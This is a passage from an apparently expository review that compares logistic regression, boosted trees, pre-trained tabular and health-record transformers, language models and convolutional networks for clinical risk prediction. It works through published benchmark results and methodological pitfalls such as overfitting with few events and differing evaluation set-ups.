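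An older simulation gives some idea of how much structure neural networks find in clinical tables. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) fitted a neural network to each of three patient cohorts, used it to generate new outcomes, and then tested how well regression and a new network predicted them. The AUROC was 0.802 for regression and 0.804 for the new network in head and neck cancer, and 0.782 and 0.791 in minor head injury. In severe brain injury, the network's AUROC was 0.040 higher. The original networks learned from only 1,282 to 3,181 patients and may have missed subtler patterns, so these results are weak evidence about the patterns in a large registry.

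Tables from other fields are often less additive. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) ranked 19 algorithms by accuracy on 98 public tables. The linear model had an average rank of 12.2, compared with 5.5 for CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model. Regression may suit clinical tables better because doctors tend to record variables for which risk rises or falls steadily.

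### Too few events for a flexible model

Even when a table contains interactions, a model needs enough patients with the outcome to distinguish real interactions from chance. A regression on ten variables estimates 11 numbers. A single tree with five levels of splits can sort patients into 32 groups, each with its own risk to estimate, and a random forest has hundreds of trees.

Ding, Xuan and Li (2026), in *Deep learning and body composition model for predicting postoperative complications*, trained models on 99 patients who had colorectal cancer surgery at a hospital in Hefei, China. Of these patients, 36 had complications within 30 days. A pre-trained network converted each patient's CT scans into 6,144 numbers, from which the researchers selected 24 and combined them into a score. They fed this score to six algorithms and tested the results on 55 patients from a second hospital, 15 of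 whom had complications. Four of the algorithms were:

| Algorithm | AUROC, training | AUROC, validation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.031 |
| Random forest | 0.983 | 0.783 | 0.200 |
| XGBoost | 0.994 | 0.782 | 0.212 |
| LightGBM | 0.897 | 0.760 | 0.137 |

The forest clearly overfitted, with a 95% interval of 0.963 to 0.997 in training and 0.666 to 0.907 in validation. Ding and colleagues count 36 events per variable for these models, which implies that the score was their only input. A regression on a single input can only rank patients in the order of their scores or in reverse, whereas a forest can cut the score into narrow bands and base its prediction for each band on the outcomes of the few training patients in it.

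Whether regression is better at the second hospital is much less certain. Its validation interval, 0.700 to 0.936, includes the estimates for all the other algorithms. Ding and colleagues also picked regression as the best method partly because of its validation results, which biases the comparison in its favour. Their clinical comparison model used only body mass index (AUROC 0.678), so the score's lead over it is little evidence of deep learning's advantage over a good clinical model.

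The figure of 36 events per variable is also misleading, because the researchers used the same 36 events to choose among 6,144 candidates, which is 0.006 events per candidate. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review of models for women who have had diabetes in pregnancy, counts events in a similar way. It lists one study with 21 cases and seven variables as having three events per variable. But the researchers chose those seven from more than 300 blood lipids and four clinical variables, so they had fewer than 0.07 events per candidate. They used logistic regression, which offers little protection against overfitting when researchers first search through hundreds of variables.

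In the 2014 simulation, van der Ploeg and colleagues measured how far the AUROC fell from training to validation patients. The fall was generally small for logistic regression with 20 to 50 events per variable, but it could exceed 0.01 for neural networks and random forests even with over 200. The forests still ranked validation patients about as well as the regressions did, so a large fall shows that the training AUROC is unreliable, not necessarily that the model is poor. The simulation somewhat overstates the forests' performance because it enlarged each cohort by copying patients, and copies of the same patient could appear in both training and validation.

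Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues tested the sample sizes that a standard formula recommends for keeping logistic regression's average error in predicted risk small. When they tested each method on outcomes generated by its own kind of model, boosting needed two to three times the recommended number of patients, and random forests missed the target even with 12 times the recommended number. When the outcomes followed a pattern that matched none of the methods, both boosting and a simple regression reached the target with 12 times the recommended number. Regression's ability to work with fewer patients therefore depends partly on its assumptions being roughly right.

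Machine-learning models need more events per variable than regression models, but in practice they often have fewer. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues cite a review in which the median was 3.4 events per variable for machine-learning models and 8 for regression models.

### Why trees beat networks on ordinary tables

Sample size and additivity explain why regression is competitive, but not why boosted trees, which are also flexible, so often outperformed networks. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared trees and networks in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, using 45 tables from various fields, mostly with up to 10,000 training rows. They tried about 400 settings of each model on each table, and trees performed better however much the networks were tuned. They then altered the data to see what widened or narrowed the gap.

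In a first experiment, researchers smoothed the training outcomes by replacing each with an average over similar rows, which blurs sharp steps. Light smoothing markedly reduced the accuracy of the trees but barely affected the networks. This suggests that the trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks had missed. A tree can represent a jump in risk at age 75 with one split, while a network tends to fit a gradual slope.

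Uninformative columns were another source of the gap. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the least useful half of the columns, boosted trees lost little accuracy. Adding columns of random noise widened the gap between trees and a residual network. The noise had less effect on the FT-Transformer, the type of network that later led in the surgical benchmark of five million operations.

Rotation helps explain this difference. Suppose an analyst puts age $a$ and creatinine $c$ (a blood measure of kidney function) on a common scale and replaces them with two mixtures:

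$$u = 0.8a + 0.6c, \qquad v = -0.6a + 0.8c$$

The mixing loses no information, since $a = 0.8u - 0.6v$. An ordinary network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can undo the mixing with different weights and learns equally well from either version. A tree splits on one column at a time. The single split at age 75 becomes a slanted line in $u$ and $v$, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase of many splits. When Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated all the columns of their tables, the networks went from losing to the trees to beating them.

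In a real table, though, age and creatinine each mean something on their own. An ordinary network doesn't use that fact, so it has to search all possible mixtures of columns for the useless directions. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, any method unaffected by rotating the data needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Rotation does affect the FT-Transformer, because it processes each column separately before combining them.

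These results need care when applied to medicine. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed missing values and balanced the outcomes, whereas hospital tables have many missing values and few events. They also dropped tables on which a simple linear model came within 5% of both a residual network and boosted trees, because those scores might already be close to the best possible. That filter excludes the nearly additive tables that are common in clinical prediction. Regression keeps up with networks because it has few weights to estimate. Rotation doesn't explain its performance, since logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights is equally unaffected by it.

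Later work supports only part of the explanation. McElfresh and colleagues extended the comparison to 176 tables and again found that boosted trees beat networks on average, especially when columns were skewed or had extreme values, as is common in laboratory results. This weakness is separate from the networks' trouble with irregular functions, which Grinsztajn and colleagues found even after reshaping every column into a bell curve for the networks. The evidence on uninformative columns was mixed. A residual network did worse when a table had many columns relative to its rows, but networks as a group did relatively better.

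McElfresh and colleagues also found that the choice between networks and boosted trees often made little difference. On about a third of the tables, light tuning of CatBoost improved performance more than choosing between the best network and the best boosted trees. The main exception among the networks was TabPFN, which was pre-trained on synthetic tables and performed about as well as CatBoost.

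More surprisingly, boosted trees did relatively better on larger tables, and XGBoost was the best of all 19 algorithms on the seven largest. If networks lacked only data, they should have done relatively better on the larger tables instead. But large and small tables differ in other ways, and each training run was limited to two hours, which could have held back a slow network on a large table. More rows therefore do not guarantee that deep learning will win, but more patients could still help a network on a given clinical task.

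Researchers still disagree about which property of tables matters most. *Closing the gap on tabular data with Fourier and Implicit Categorical Features* (2026) points to numerical columns that behave like categories, such as a code in which 3 is not "more" than 2. Grinsztajn and colleagues had found that most of the gap remained on tables with only numerical columns, but their test could not rule out this explanation if some of those columns behaved like categories. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained trees with gradient descent, the method normally used for networks, and reports state-of-the-art results on complex tables. This fits the view that trees suit tables because they split one column at a time, regardless of how they learn the splits.

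### When deep learning should have a real advantage

Taken together, these causes imply that a network trained from scratch should beat a good regression when most of the following hold:

- The regression is well below the ceiling set by the variables.
- Risk depends on curves or interactions that the analyst has not coded, particularly ones that reverse the effect of a variable.
- These patterns are fairly smooth and involve many columns, since trees handle sharp cut-offs in a few columns better.
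- The training data contain many events for each candidate variable, probably hundreds.

Neural networks are better suited to images and signals than to patient tables, because they can use the arrangement of the inputs, and splitting on one column at a time is not an advantage there.

Boosted trees offer an easy check on the first two conditions, because they find curves and interactions automatically. The check seems to work in the large surgical studies collected by Fukuyo and colleagues. In the three studies where boosting led logistic regression by about 0.01 or less, deep learning led it by at most 0.007. In the four where boosting had a larger lead, deep learning led by 0.010 to 0.092. If a network shows a large lead on a table where well-tuned boosted trees show none, the comparison needs checking before the lead is attributed to the network's architecture.

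## Pre-trained models for tables, health records and text

Pre-training can make up for a shortage of events in a hospital's own data, because the network has already learned from artificial tables, the records of millions of other patients, or ordinary text. Most of the networks in the comparisons so far were not pre-trained, so their near-ties with simpler models on patient tables do not establish how well pre-trained models perform.

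### How TabPFN predicts from a table

TabPFN is a transformer for tabular data. It learns from artificial tables, and its pre-training repeats these steps millions of times:

1. A program invents a rule that links some columns to an outcome and uses it to generate a table.
2. The program hides the outcome in some of the rows.
3. The network receives the whole table and outputs a probability for each hidden outcome.
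4. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the hidden outcomes and adjusts the network's weights.

Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,D)}\left[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x$ is a new row, $y$ is its outcome and $q$ is the probability that the network gives to that outcome. This average is lowest when $q$ equals the probability that follows from Bayes' rule, given all the ways in which the program could have generated the table.

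A small invented case illustrates the effect. Suppose that in half of all artificial tables a blood marker has no effect and everyone has a 50% risk, while in the other half a high marker means a 90% risk. A new table has three labelled patients with a high marker, and all three had the outcome. The probability of that result is $0.5^3 = 0.125$ if the marker has no effect and $0.9^3 = 0.729$ if it has one. The marker therefore matters with probability $0.729/(0.729+0.125) = 0.85$, and the best prediction for a fourth patient with a high marker is

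$$0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.84$$

A model that relied on the three patients alone would predict 100%. Training on many such tables moves the network's prediction towards 84%. This training protects TabPFN against overfitting when events are few, as long as the artificial tables resemble real ones.

After pre-training, the network's weights stay fixed. A researcher gives it data on the labelled patients and the new patients together, and it returns a risk for each new patient. Its layers alternate between comparing columns and comparing rows, so each new patient's risk draws on the labelled patients. In the version described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the software repeats this on several reordered and transformed copies of the table and averages the predictions.

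Comparing every row with every other row takes a lot of computing time. For a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns, the time grows in proportion to $r^2c + rc^2$, with $c$ capped at 500, so doubling the number of patients in a long table roughly quadruples it. Prior Labs recommends at most 1,000 rows for the original TabPFN, 10,000 for version 2 and 50,000 for version 2.5. The surgical benchmark of five million operations has 100 times as many rows as the largest of these limits and would need 10,000 times as many row comparisons.

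### TabPFN on general and clinical tables

TabPFN-2.5 is a clear success for deep learning on general benchmarks. Prior Labs tested it on TabArena, a public collection of 51 tables chosen from 1,053 candidates. With default settings, the model outperformed tuned boosted trees and matched AutoGluon, which takes four hours to tune and combine many models, including TabPFN's previous version. It beat XGBoost with default settings on every classification table with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and on 87% of larger ones with up to 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

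XGBoost with default settings is a weak baseline, because tuning often improves boosted trees. The wins over tuned trees are stronger evidence, although the company was testing its own model.

A larger comparison by other researchers, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found much closer results. They collected 3,030 public tables and ran version 2 of TabPFN on the 1,815 small enough for it. They then compared the best score from each family of models. Boosted trees won on 31.6% of the tables, ordinary neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. These figures somewhat understate TabPFN's performance, because they compare one model with the best of three boosted-tree packages and the best of several networks. TabPFN had the best average rank of any single model.

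Jiang and colleagues did not tune any of the models, so their results show each model's performance with default settings. The tables on which TabPFN performed best had 2,773 rows on average, compared with 6,144 for boosted trees and 8,260 for ordinary networks. TabPFN's result fits its design for small tables, but the result for ordinary networks conflicts with McElfresh and colleagues' finding that boosted trees did relatively better on larger tables. The two studies agree that boosted trees suit skewed columns. Jiang and colleagues may have understated this strength, because they trimmed extreme values and transformed numerical columns for every model.

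Prior Labs counts more than 50 published uses of TabPFN in healthcare, more than in any other field. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how well it performs there, comparing it with twelve established methods on twelve clinical tasks. The outcomes include survival, the spread of cancer and disease status, and the cohorts range from 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best established method in two of the twelve tasks (16.7%). Most differences in AUROC were within 0.02, and TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times longer.

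TabPFN's two wins in twelve tasks are compatible with it being the best single choice. If all thirteen methods were equally good, each would win about one of the twelve tasks by chance. To win a task, TabPFN also had to beat whichever of the other twelve methods did best on it, and a hospital cannot know in advance which one that will be. But the differences were small, so TabPFN does not make good established models obsolete. At least one cohort was also larger than the 50,000 rows recommended for version 2.5.

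Pham and colleagues compared regression, boosted trees, ordinary deep networks and TabPFN-type models on small clinical data sets and large intensive care cohorts. The TabPFN-type models did well with little training data and only moderately rare outcomes. They became less reliable as the data included more patients, more varied columns and rarer outcomes.

One cause is a common workaround for large tables, in which the software retrieves a limited number of similar labelled patients for each new patient and gives the network only those. When most columns are unrelated to the outcome, patients who are similar overall may not be similar in the columns that predict it. Rare outcomes cause a further problem. Leaks after weight-loss surgery affected 0.2% of patients in the US registry, so 500 labelled patients drawn at random would include only one leak on average.

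Pham and colleagues trained a similarity measure on the task itself, so that columns related to the outcome counted for more. This raised the AUPRC by 7.0% when the data had many columns and by up to 12.2% when outcomes were very rare. These gains are relative, so a 12.2% improvement would raise an AUPRC from 0.100 to 0.112.

### How a transformer reads a health record

TabPFN needs a table, but other transformers read a health record directly as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. CLMBR, a model from Stanford University, learned to predict the next code from the codes before it. For example, after codes for chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, it should give a higher probability to a heart attack code. This training needs no manual labels, because the record already contains the next code.

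In *EHRSHOT*, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a version of CLMBR with 141 million weights on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. To predict a particular outcome, they kept those weights fixed, used the model to condense each patient's history into a list of numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers instead of to hand-made columns.

Some models also take the time between visits as input. *CEHR-XGPT* (Pang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer from Columbia University whose input includes a separate code for each gap length in days, up to 1,080 days, and a single code for anything longer. The record begins with the year it starts and the patient's age, sex and race, and markers show where each visit begins and ends.

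Count features discard most of this. Suppose two patients have each had two admissions for heart failure. One had both in the past month, while the other had one last month and one six years ago. A simple total is 2 for both. Dividing the history into time windows restores part of the difference. If $n_{g,w}$ is the number of events from code group $g$ in window $w$, and the windows are the past year and everything earlier, then the patients have

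$$(n_{g,\text{recent}},\; n_{g,\text{earlier}}) = (2, 0) \quad\text{and}\quad (1, 1)$$

The order of events within a window is still lost. A patient whose kidneys failed after starting a drug looks the same as one who started the drug after kidney failure, if both events fell in the past year. A transformer can learn to use the order, but this helps only if the order predicts the outcome and the training data include enough such cases.

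### EHRSHOT and its two rankings

Researchers have not agreed on how much these health-record models add. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of such models on 14 tasks at Columbia, attributes this partly to a lack of clinically meaningful tasks and varied tests. Two studies of the same patients in EHRSHOT, a public data set from Stanford, ranked the models in opposite orders, which shows how much the answer can depend on the set-up.

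The data set has 6,739 patients, with an average of about 6,200 coded events each, and defines 15 tasks. Nine have yes-or-no outcomes, three about the course of a hospital stay and six about new diagnoses. The *EHRSHOT* website lists the prediction time as 11:59 pm on the day of admission for long stays and transfers to intensive care, and 11:59 pm on the day of discharge for readmission within 30 days and new diagnoses within a year.

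Wornow and colleagues designed EHRSHOT to test learning from few labelled examples. They compared CLMBR with LightGBM trained on count features. They trained each model on $k$ examples with the outcome and $k$ without, and chose its settings using another $k$ of each. With up to 64 examples of each kind, CLMBR had the higher average AUROC in all four groups of tasks. This advantage of pre-training matters because a hospital may have only a few dozen patients with a rare condition.

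CLMBR's lead usually shrank as the number of examples grew, and for new diagnoses the boosted trees overtook it above 64 examples. One reason Wornow and colleagues suggest is that predicting the next code is poor preparation for predicting events up to a year away. Another is that a few codes may point strongly to a diagnosis, and trees can find them easily once they have enough examples.

The public leaderboard gives results for models trained on all the labelled examples. Pang and colleagues reproduce its AUROCs for the simpler models and CLMBR. The patient counts below come from the original version of the data set, which Stanford changed slightly before its public release.

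| Task | Test patients with outcome | CLMBR | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care transfer | 75 | 0.848 | 0.799 | 0.701 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 412 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Readmission | 151 | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.751 |
| **Average, hospital outcomes** | | **0.824** | **0.774** | **0.719** |
| Heart attack | 115 | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.678 |
| Coeliac disease | 13 | 0.557 | 0.723 | 0.758 |
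| Pancreatic cancer | 40 | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| High blood pressure | 130 | 0.718 | 0.637 | 0.689 |
| Lupus | 19 | 0.747 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
| High blood lipids | 133 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| **Average, new diagnoses** | | **0.707** | **0.719** | **0.749** |

CLMBR scores 0.050 higher than boosted trees on hospital outcomes, with a consistent lead across all three, but 0.012 lower on new diagnoses. That deficit depends on one task, coeliac disease, which only 13 test patients had. Without it, CLMBR would average 0.736 on new diagnoses, ahead of boosted trees at 0.718 but still behind logistic regression at 0.747.

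Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, repeated the comparison on eight of the nine yes-or-no tasks, leaving out coeliac disease. They also added a system based on language models. When they used the earliest prediction for each patient, the AUROCs were:

| Task | Count features | CLMBR | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care transfer | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
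| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Readmission | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| High blood pressure | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |
| High blood lipids | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |

Count models performed best on five of the eight tasks, though their lead on intensive care transfer was only 0.0004. The language models performed best on the other three, and CLMBR on none. Count models scored higher than CLMBR on seven tasks, with an average lead of 0.029 across all eight. Results were similar using only the latest prediction for each patient, with count models best on four of seven tasks, the language models on two and CLMBR on one. Gao and colleagues left readmission out of that analysis because only 0.5% of patients had the outcome. A low rate is expected, since a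 visit that leads to a readmission is rarely a patient's last.

The two set-ups differed in at least three ways:

| | Leaderboard | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Count features | individual codes and their broader categories | 388 groups of diagnoses and drugs, in two time windows |
| Predictions per patient | often several | one |
| Final model on top of CLMBR | logistic regression | LightGBM or TabPFN |

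The later study probably had better count features. Gao and colleagues combined related codes, such as all those for heart disease caused by narrowed arteries, instead of keeping a column for each code. The count models did better with this grouping in every task. The studies may differ less in their use of time windows, because *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) describes count features that follow the EHRSHOT approach and also use windows, such as the last 90 days and the 90 days before that.

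But better count features explain only part of the reversal. On the three hospital outcomes, CLMBR's average AUROC fell by 0.052, from 0.824 to 0.772, while the count models' average rose by 0.026, from 0.774 to 0.801. CLMBR went from 0.050 ahead to 0.028 behind, and about two-thirds of that 0.078 swing comes from its lower scores. Its largest fall was for readmission, where it dropped from 0.810 to 0.696 while the count models stayed at 0.741.

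Using one prediction per patient may explain part of that fall. In the original test set, 151 patients had 260 readmissions. When a patient appears several times, the record before a later visit already contains the earlier readmissions, which strongly predict another. Choosing the earliest visit removes many of these cases and leaves CLMBR with less history. For long stays, the median patient had codes from 9 dates before the earliest prediction and from 19 before the latest. CLMBR came out ahead only for long stays with the latest prediction.

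The choice of final model also mattered. For predicting transfer to intensive care, CLMBR's AUROC was 0.746 with LightGBM as the final model and 0.825 with TabPFN. Gao and colleagues did not report CLMBR with logistic regression, which the original study used, so they may have underestimated CLMBR. They changed the features, the patients' visits and the final model together, so we cannot tell from their results how much each change contributed.

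In four of the five tasks that the count models won, the better count model was TabPFN, which is itself a pre-trained transformer, so the later ranking is not a defeat for deep learning in general. On the same count features, TabPFN averaged 0.779 over the eight tasks, compared with 0.770 for LightGBM. Reading the codes in order with CLMBR was the weaker approach, and one likely reason is that order adds little for these outcomes. Gao and colleagues examined LightGBM on four tasks and found that the five most influential columns all came from the most recent year.

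Newer record models have done better than CLMBR on the leaderboard tasks. MOTOR, another pre-trained transformer, learned to predict when thousands of different events would occur, which should suit year-long predictions better than learning to predict the next code. It averaged 0.836 on hospital outcomes and 0.756 on new diagnoses. CEHR-XGPT was pre-trained on Columbia patients but reached 0.833 and 0.759 after further training on the Stanford tasks. On new diagnoses, the two models beat logistic regression, which scored 0.749, by only 0.007 and 0.010. On hospital outcomes, they beat the leaderboard's boosted trees by about 0.06, but none of these studies compared them with models using the better count features of Gao and colleagues.

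### Larger gains in larger record collections

Some outcomes in EHRSHOT occur in so few patients that the result on one task can decide how models rank. Pang and colleagues also tested their model, CEHR-XGPT, on six outcomes at Columbia, in cohorts of 48,314 to 722,295 patients. After further training on each task, it had a higher AUROC than logistic regression on count features for all six. The gap ranged from 0.013 for death within a year of going home from hospital to 0.089 for hospital admission over two years. For stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, the AUROC was 0.783 for CEHR-XGPT and 0.705 for logistic regression.

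These gaps are large and, with cohorts of this size, unlikely to be due to chance. But the regression used the software's default settings, and Pang and colleagues did not include boosted trees. The comparison therefore suggests that pre-trained record models can beat a basic regression on counts by a wide margin, but it does not show how they compare with the best simpler model.

*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2025) does include boosted trees, comparing XGBoost with MOTOR and with CEHR-GPT, a Columbia model from the same family as CEHR-XGPT. The records come from All of Us, a US research programme, and cover about 38,000 people who had cancer and 210,000 who did not. The AUROCs below are for predictions made three years before diagnosis. The "four kinds of data" are diagnoses, drugs, procedures and demographics.

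| Cancer | XGBoost, diagnoses only | XGBoost, four kinds of data | CEHR-GPT, same four kinds | MOTOR, also tests and observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.901 |
| Prostate | 0.884 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Colorectal | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.878 |
| Lung | 0.770 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Ovarian | 0.751 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Pancreatic | 0.655 | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
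| Liver | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.933 |
| Stomach | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.798 |
| **Average** | **0.763** | **0.818** | **0.853** | **0.879** |

The table helps separate the effect of new information from the effect of the model. Giving XGBoost three more kinds of data raised its average AUROC by 0.056. Replacing XGBoost with CEHR-GPT on the same kinds of data added another 0.035. MOTOR scored 0.026 higher than CEHR-GPT, but it also received laboratory tests and other observations, so that difference combines both effects. A paper that compared MOTOR with an XGBoost model given only diagnoses would report a gap of 0.117, about half of which XGBoost could close with the three additional kinds of data.

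The gain of 0.035 is still substantial. It can fairly be attributed to pre-training, even though CEHR-GPT had learned from other patients' records, because XGBoost has no comparable way to learn from patients without labels for the task. However, the gain was 0.115 for stomach cancer and 0.064 for pancreatic cancer, but averaged only 0.017 for the other six. The estimates for stomach cancer are also very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.536 to 0.759 for XGBoost and 0.670 to 0.857 for CEHR-GPT. Intervals this wide suggest few cases, and pre-training was also most useful in the EHRSHOT experiments when there were few cases.

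For their significance tests, Park and colleagues compared the deep models' predictions three years ahead with XGBoost's predictions one year ahead, which made the task harder for the deep models. MOTOR was still significantly better than XGBoost for breast, colorectal, lung, pancreatic and liver cancer, but CEHR-GPT was not significantly better for any of the eight cancers. MOTOR's result could be useful because two more years of warning may allow earlier treatment, but some of its advantage may come from laboratory tests that XGBoost did not receive.

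Even XGBoost with diagnoses alone was much better than some existing ways of choosing people for screening. People with certain inherited mutations made up about 1% of the All of Us population and had 4.7 times the average rate of pancreatic cancer. The 1% of people XGBoost ranked at highest risk one year before diagnosis had 15.3 times the average rate. Much of the benefit of using health records therefore does not depend on deep learning.

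### Language models as risk predictors

Large language models have a different kind of prior knowledge, learned from vast amounts of text. That text may have included the fact that a blocked bile duct can be a sign of pancreatic cancer, while a boosted-tree model has to learn the link from the patients in its training data. To use this knowledge, researchers first turn the patient's record into text. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* describes a format that begins with the patient's demographics and then lists visits from most recent to oldest.

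The simplest method is to ask the language model whether the patient will have the outcome, without training it on any labelled patients. If the model answers only yes or no, it divides patients into two groups, and its AUROC is the average of the share of patients with the outcome who get a "yes" and the share without it who get a "no". A model that flags 60% of the patients with the outcome and 20% of the others has an AUROC of (0.6 + 0.8)/2, or 0.70. Yes-or-no answers cannot rank patients within either group, so asking for a probability can give a higher AUROC.

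Early comparisons favoured simpler models. Brown and colleagues (2025) found that language models predicted clinical outcomes less well than machine-learning models trained on local data. Gao and colleagues cite that work along with a 2024 benchmark in which single language models, even with carefully written prompts, did not reliably beat count-based models. These results are not surprising, because a language model may have learned the general risk factors for readmission, but it has not learned how often they lead to readmission at a particular hospital.

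Gao and colleagues tried to combine general knowledge with local data. One language model reads a list of the patient's events, with the age at each, and writes a short summary for a given outcome, containing a risk level, the evidence for and against, and a brief explanation. A second, smaller language model learns from labelled patients to predict the outcome from these summaries. For one patient with a blocked bile duct, a bile duct infection and abdominal pain, the summary gave a moderate risk of pancreatic cancer, and the patient was later diagnosed with it.

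This system had the highest AUROC for readmission, heart attack and lupus. Its average AUROC across all eight tasks was 0.787, compared with 0.781 for the count models. That lead comes entirely from lupus, where it scored 0.837 against 0.704. Without lupus, the count models led by 0.013 on average. No more than about 20 patients in the test set had lupus, and the system had the lowest AUPRC of the three approaches on that task.

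This system used small language models from 2024, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, and Gao and colleagues found that results depended considerably on the model and the summary format. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

EHRSHOT also contains no doctors' notes, so it cannot be used to test how well language models read them, which may be these models' greatest strength. Notes can record things that have no code, such as how frail a patient looks or why a surgeon expects a difficult operation. A study that gives notes only to the language model measures the value of the notes and the model together. To separate the two, researchers can also give the notes to a simpler model, for example as word counts. In an invented example, a regression has an AUROC of 0.80 on coded data and 0.84 when word counts are added, while a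 language model reaches 0.86 on the same codes and notes. Of the 0.06 gap between the language model and the regression on coded data alone, 0.04 comes from the notes and 0.02 from the language model.

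## Medical images and signals

A simpler model can use an image only after someone has extracted variables from it. A deep network can learn its own variables from the raw pixels, so part of its advantage may come from having better variables.

### How a convolutional network finds its variables

Suppose one row of an X-ray has the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80, with the edge of the lung in the middle. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 slides along the row. At each position it multiplies the three pixels beneath it by these weights and adds the products, which gives 0, 70, 70, 0. If the patient moves and the edge shifts one pixel to the right, the results are 0, 0, 70, 70. The largest response is 70 either way, so a layer that keeps only the largest response in each area passes on the same value. In a logistic regression with a weight on the fourth pixel, however, the input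 to that weight would change from 80 to 10.

Because the same weights apply at every position in the image, the network needs few of them. A regression on an image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 weights, while a filter covering 3 by 3 pixels has nine. Training sets the filter's weights. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so edges can combine into outlines and outlines into larger structures. The same method works on an ECG, which records voltage over time instead of brightness over space.

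Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, point out that this design assumes that a pattern useful in one place is useful elsewhere, and that complex patterns consist of simpler ones. Both assumptions suit a tissue slide, where a cancer cell can appear anywhere. They are less obviously right for brain scans that software has aligned to a standard template, because each structure is then always in nearly the same place.

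### Measured features as the simpler rival

Simpler models usually take in images through radiomics, in which software calculates a fixed list of features, often within an outline of a tumour or organ. *Quantitative imaging analysis in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a 2026 review of imaging in a heart muscle disease, describes three types of feature: brightness statistics, shape and texture. Texture features capture how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. For example, a 4-by-4-pixel square with a dark left half and a bright right half has the same average brightness as a chequerboard of the same two shades, but only 4 of its 12 pairs of side-by-side pixels differ, compared with all 12 in the chequerboard.

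The features then go into a logistic regression or a tree model. In *Radiomics-Based Fundus Photography Analysis in Diabetic Retinopathy*, for example, Sadeghi, Williamson and colleagues (2026) calculated 52 features from each of 172 retinal photographs covering five stages of diabetic eye disease, and used logistic regression as part of their analysis. Researchers can trace predictions from such models back to named features. According to the heart review, deep networks often discriminate better, but what they have learned is harder to relate to the disease. Radiomics can miss a pattern for which nobody has defined a feature.

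### Electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides

*Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) is a good test of what a network gains from the raw signal. The researchers used ECGs to detect weak pumping of the heart, defined as a main chamber that ejects less than 35% of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to measure this. The researchers trained the models on 20,269 ECGs from Stanford and tested them on 11,518 other patients, 1,119 of whom had weak pumping. They also tested some of the models on patients at Columbia University and on volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British research collection.

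| Model | Input | AUROC, Stanford | AUROC, Columbia | AUROC, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | raw signal | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost | 555 measurements | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Penalised linear model | 555 measurements | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |
| XGBoost | 5 measurements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 5 measurements | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

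At Stanford, the network led the five-variable regression by 0.08. Replacing the regression with XGBoost closed 0.02 of that gap, and adding the other 550 measurements, which the ECG software produces automatically, closed another 0.04. The network's remaining 0.02 lead over this strong simpler model was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). If real, it would be useful, because the network would misorder 6% of patient pairs instead of 8%.

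Hughes and colleagues conclude that simpler models transfer better between sites, but only their UK Biobank results support this. At Columbia, the network again led the five-variable regression by 0.08. In UK Biobank, it fell well behind the regression. Only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers there had weak pumping, but the 95% intervals barely touch (0.67 to 0.78 for the network and 0.78 to 0.87 for the regression). The researchers suspect that the ECG machines processed the signal differently. They tried eight ways of preparing the signals at each outside site and reported the network's best result, so the problem was not easy to fix.

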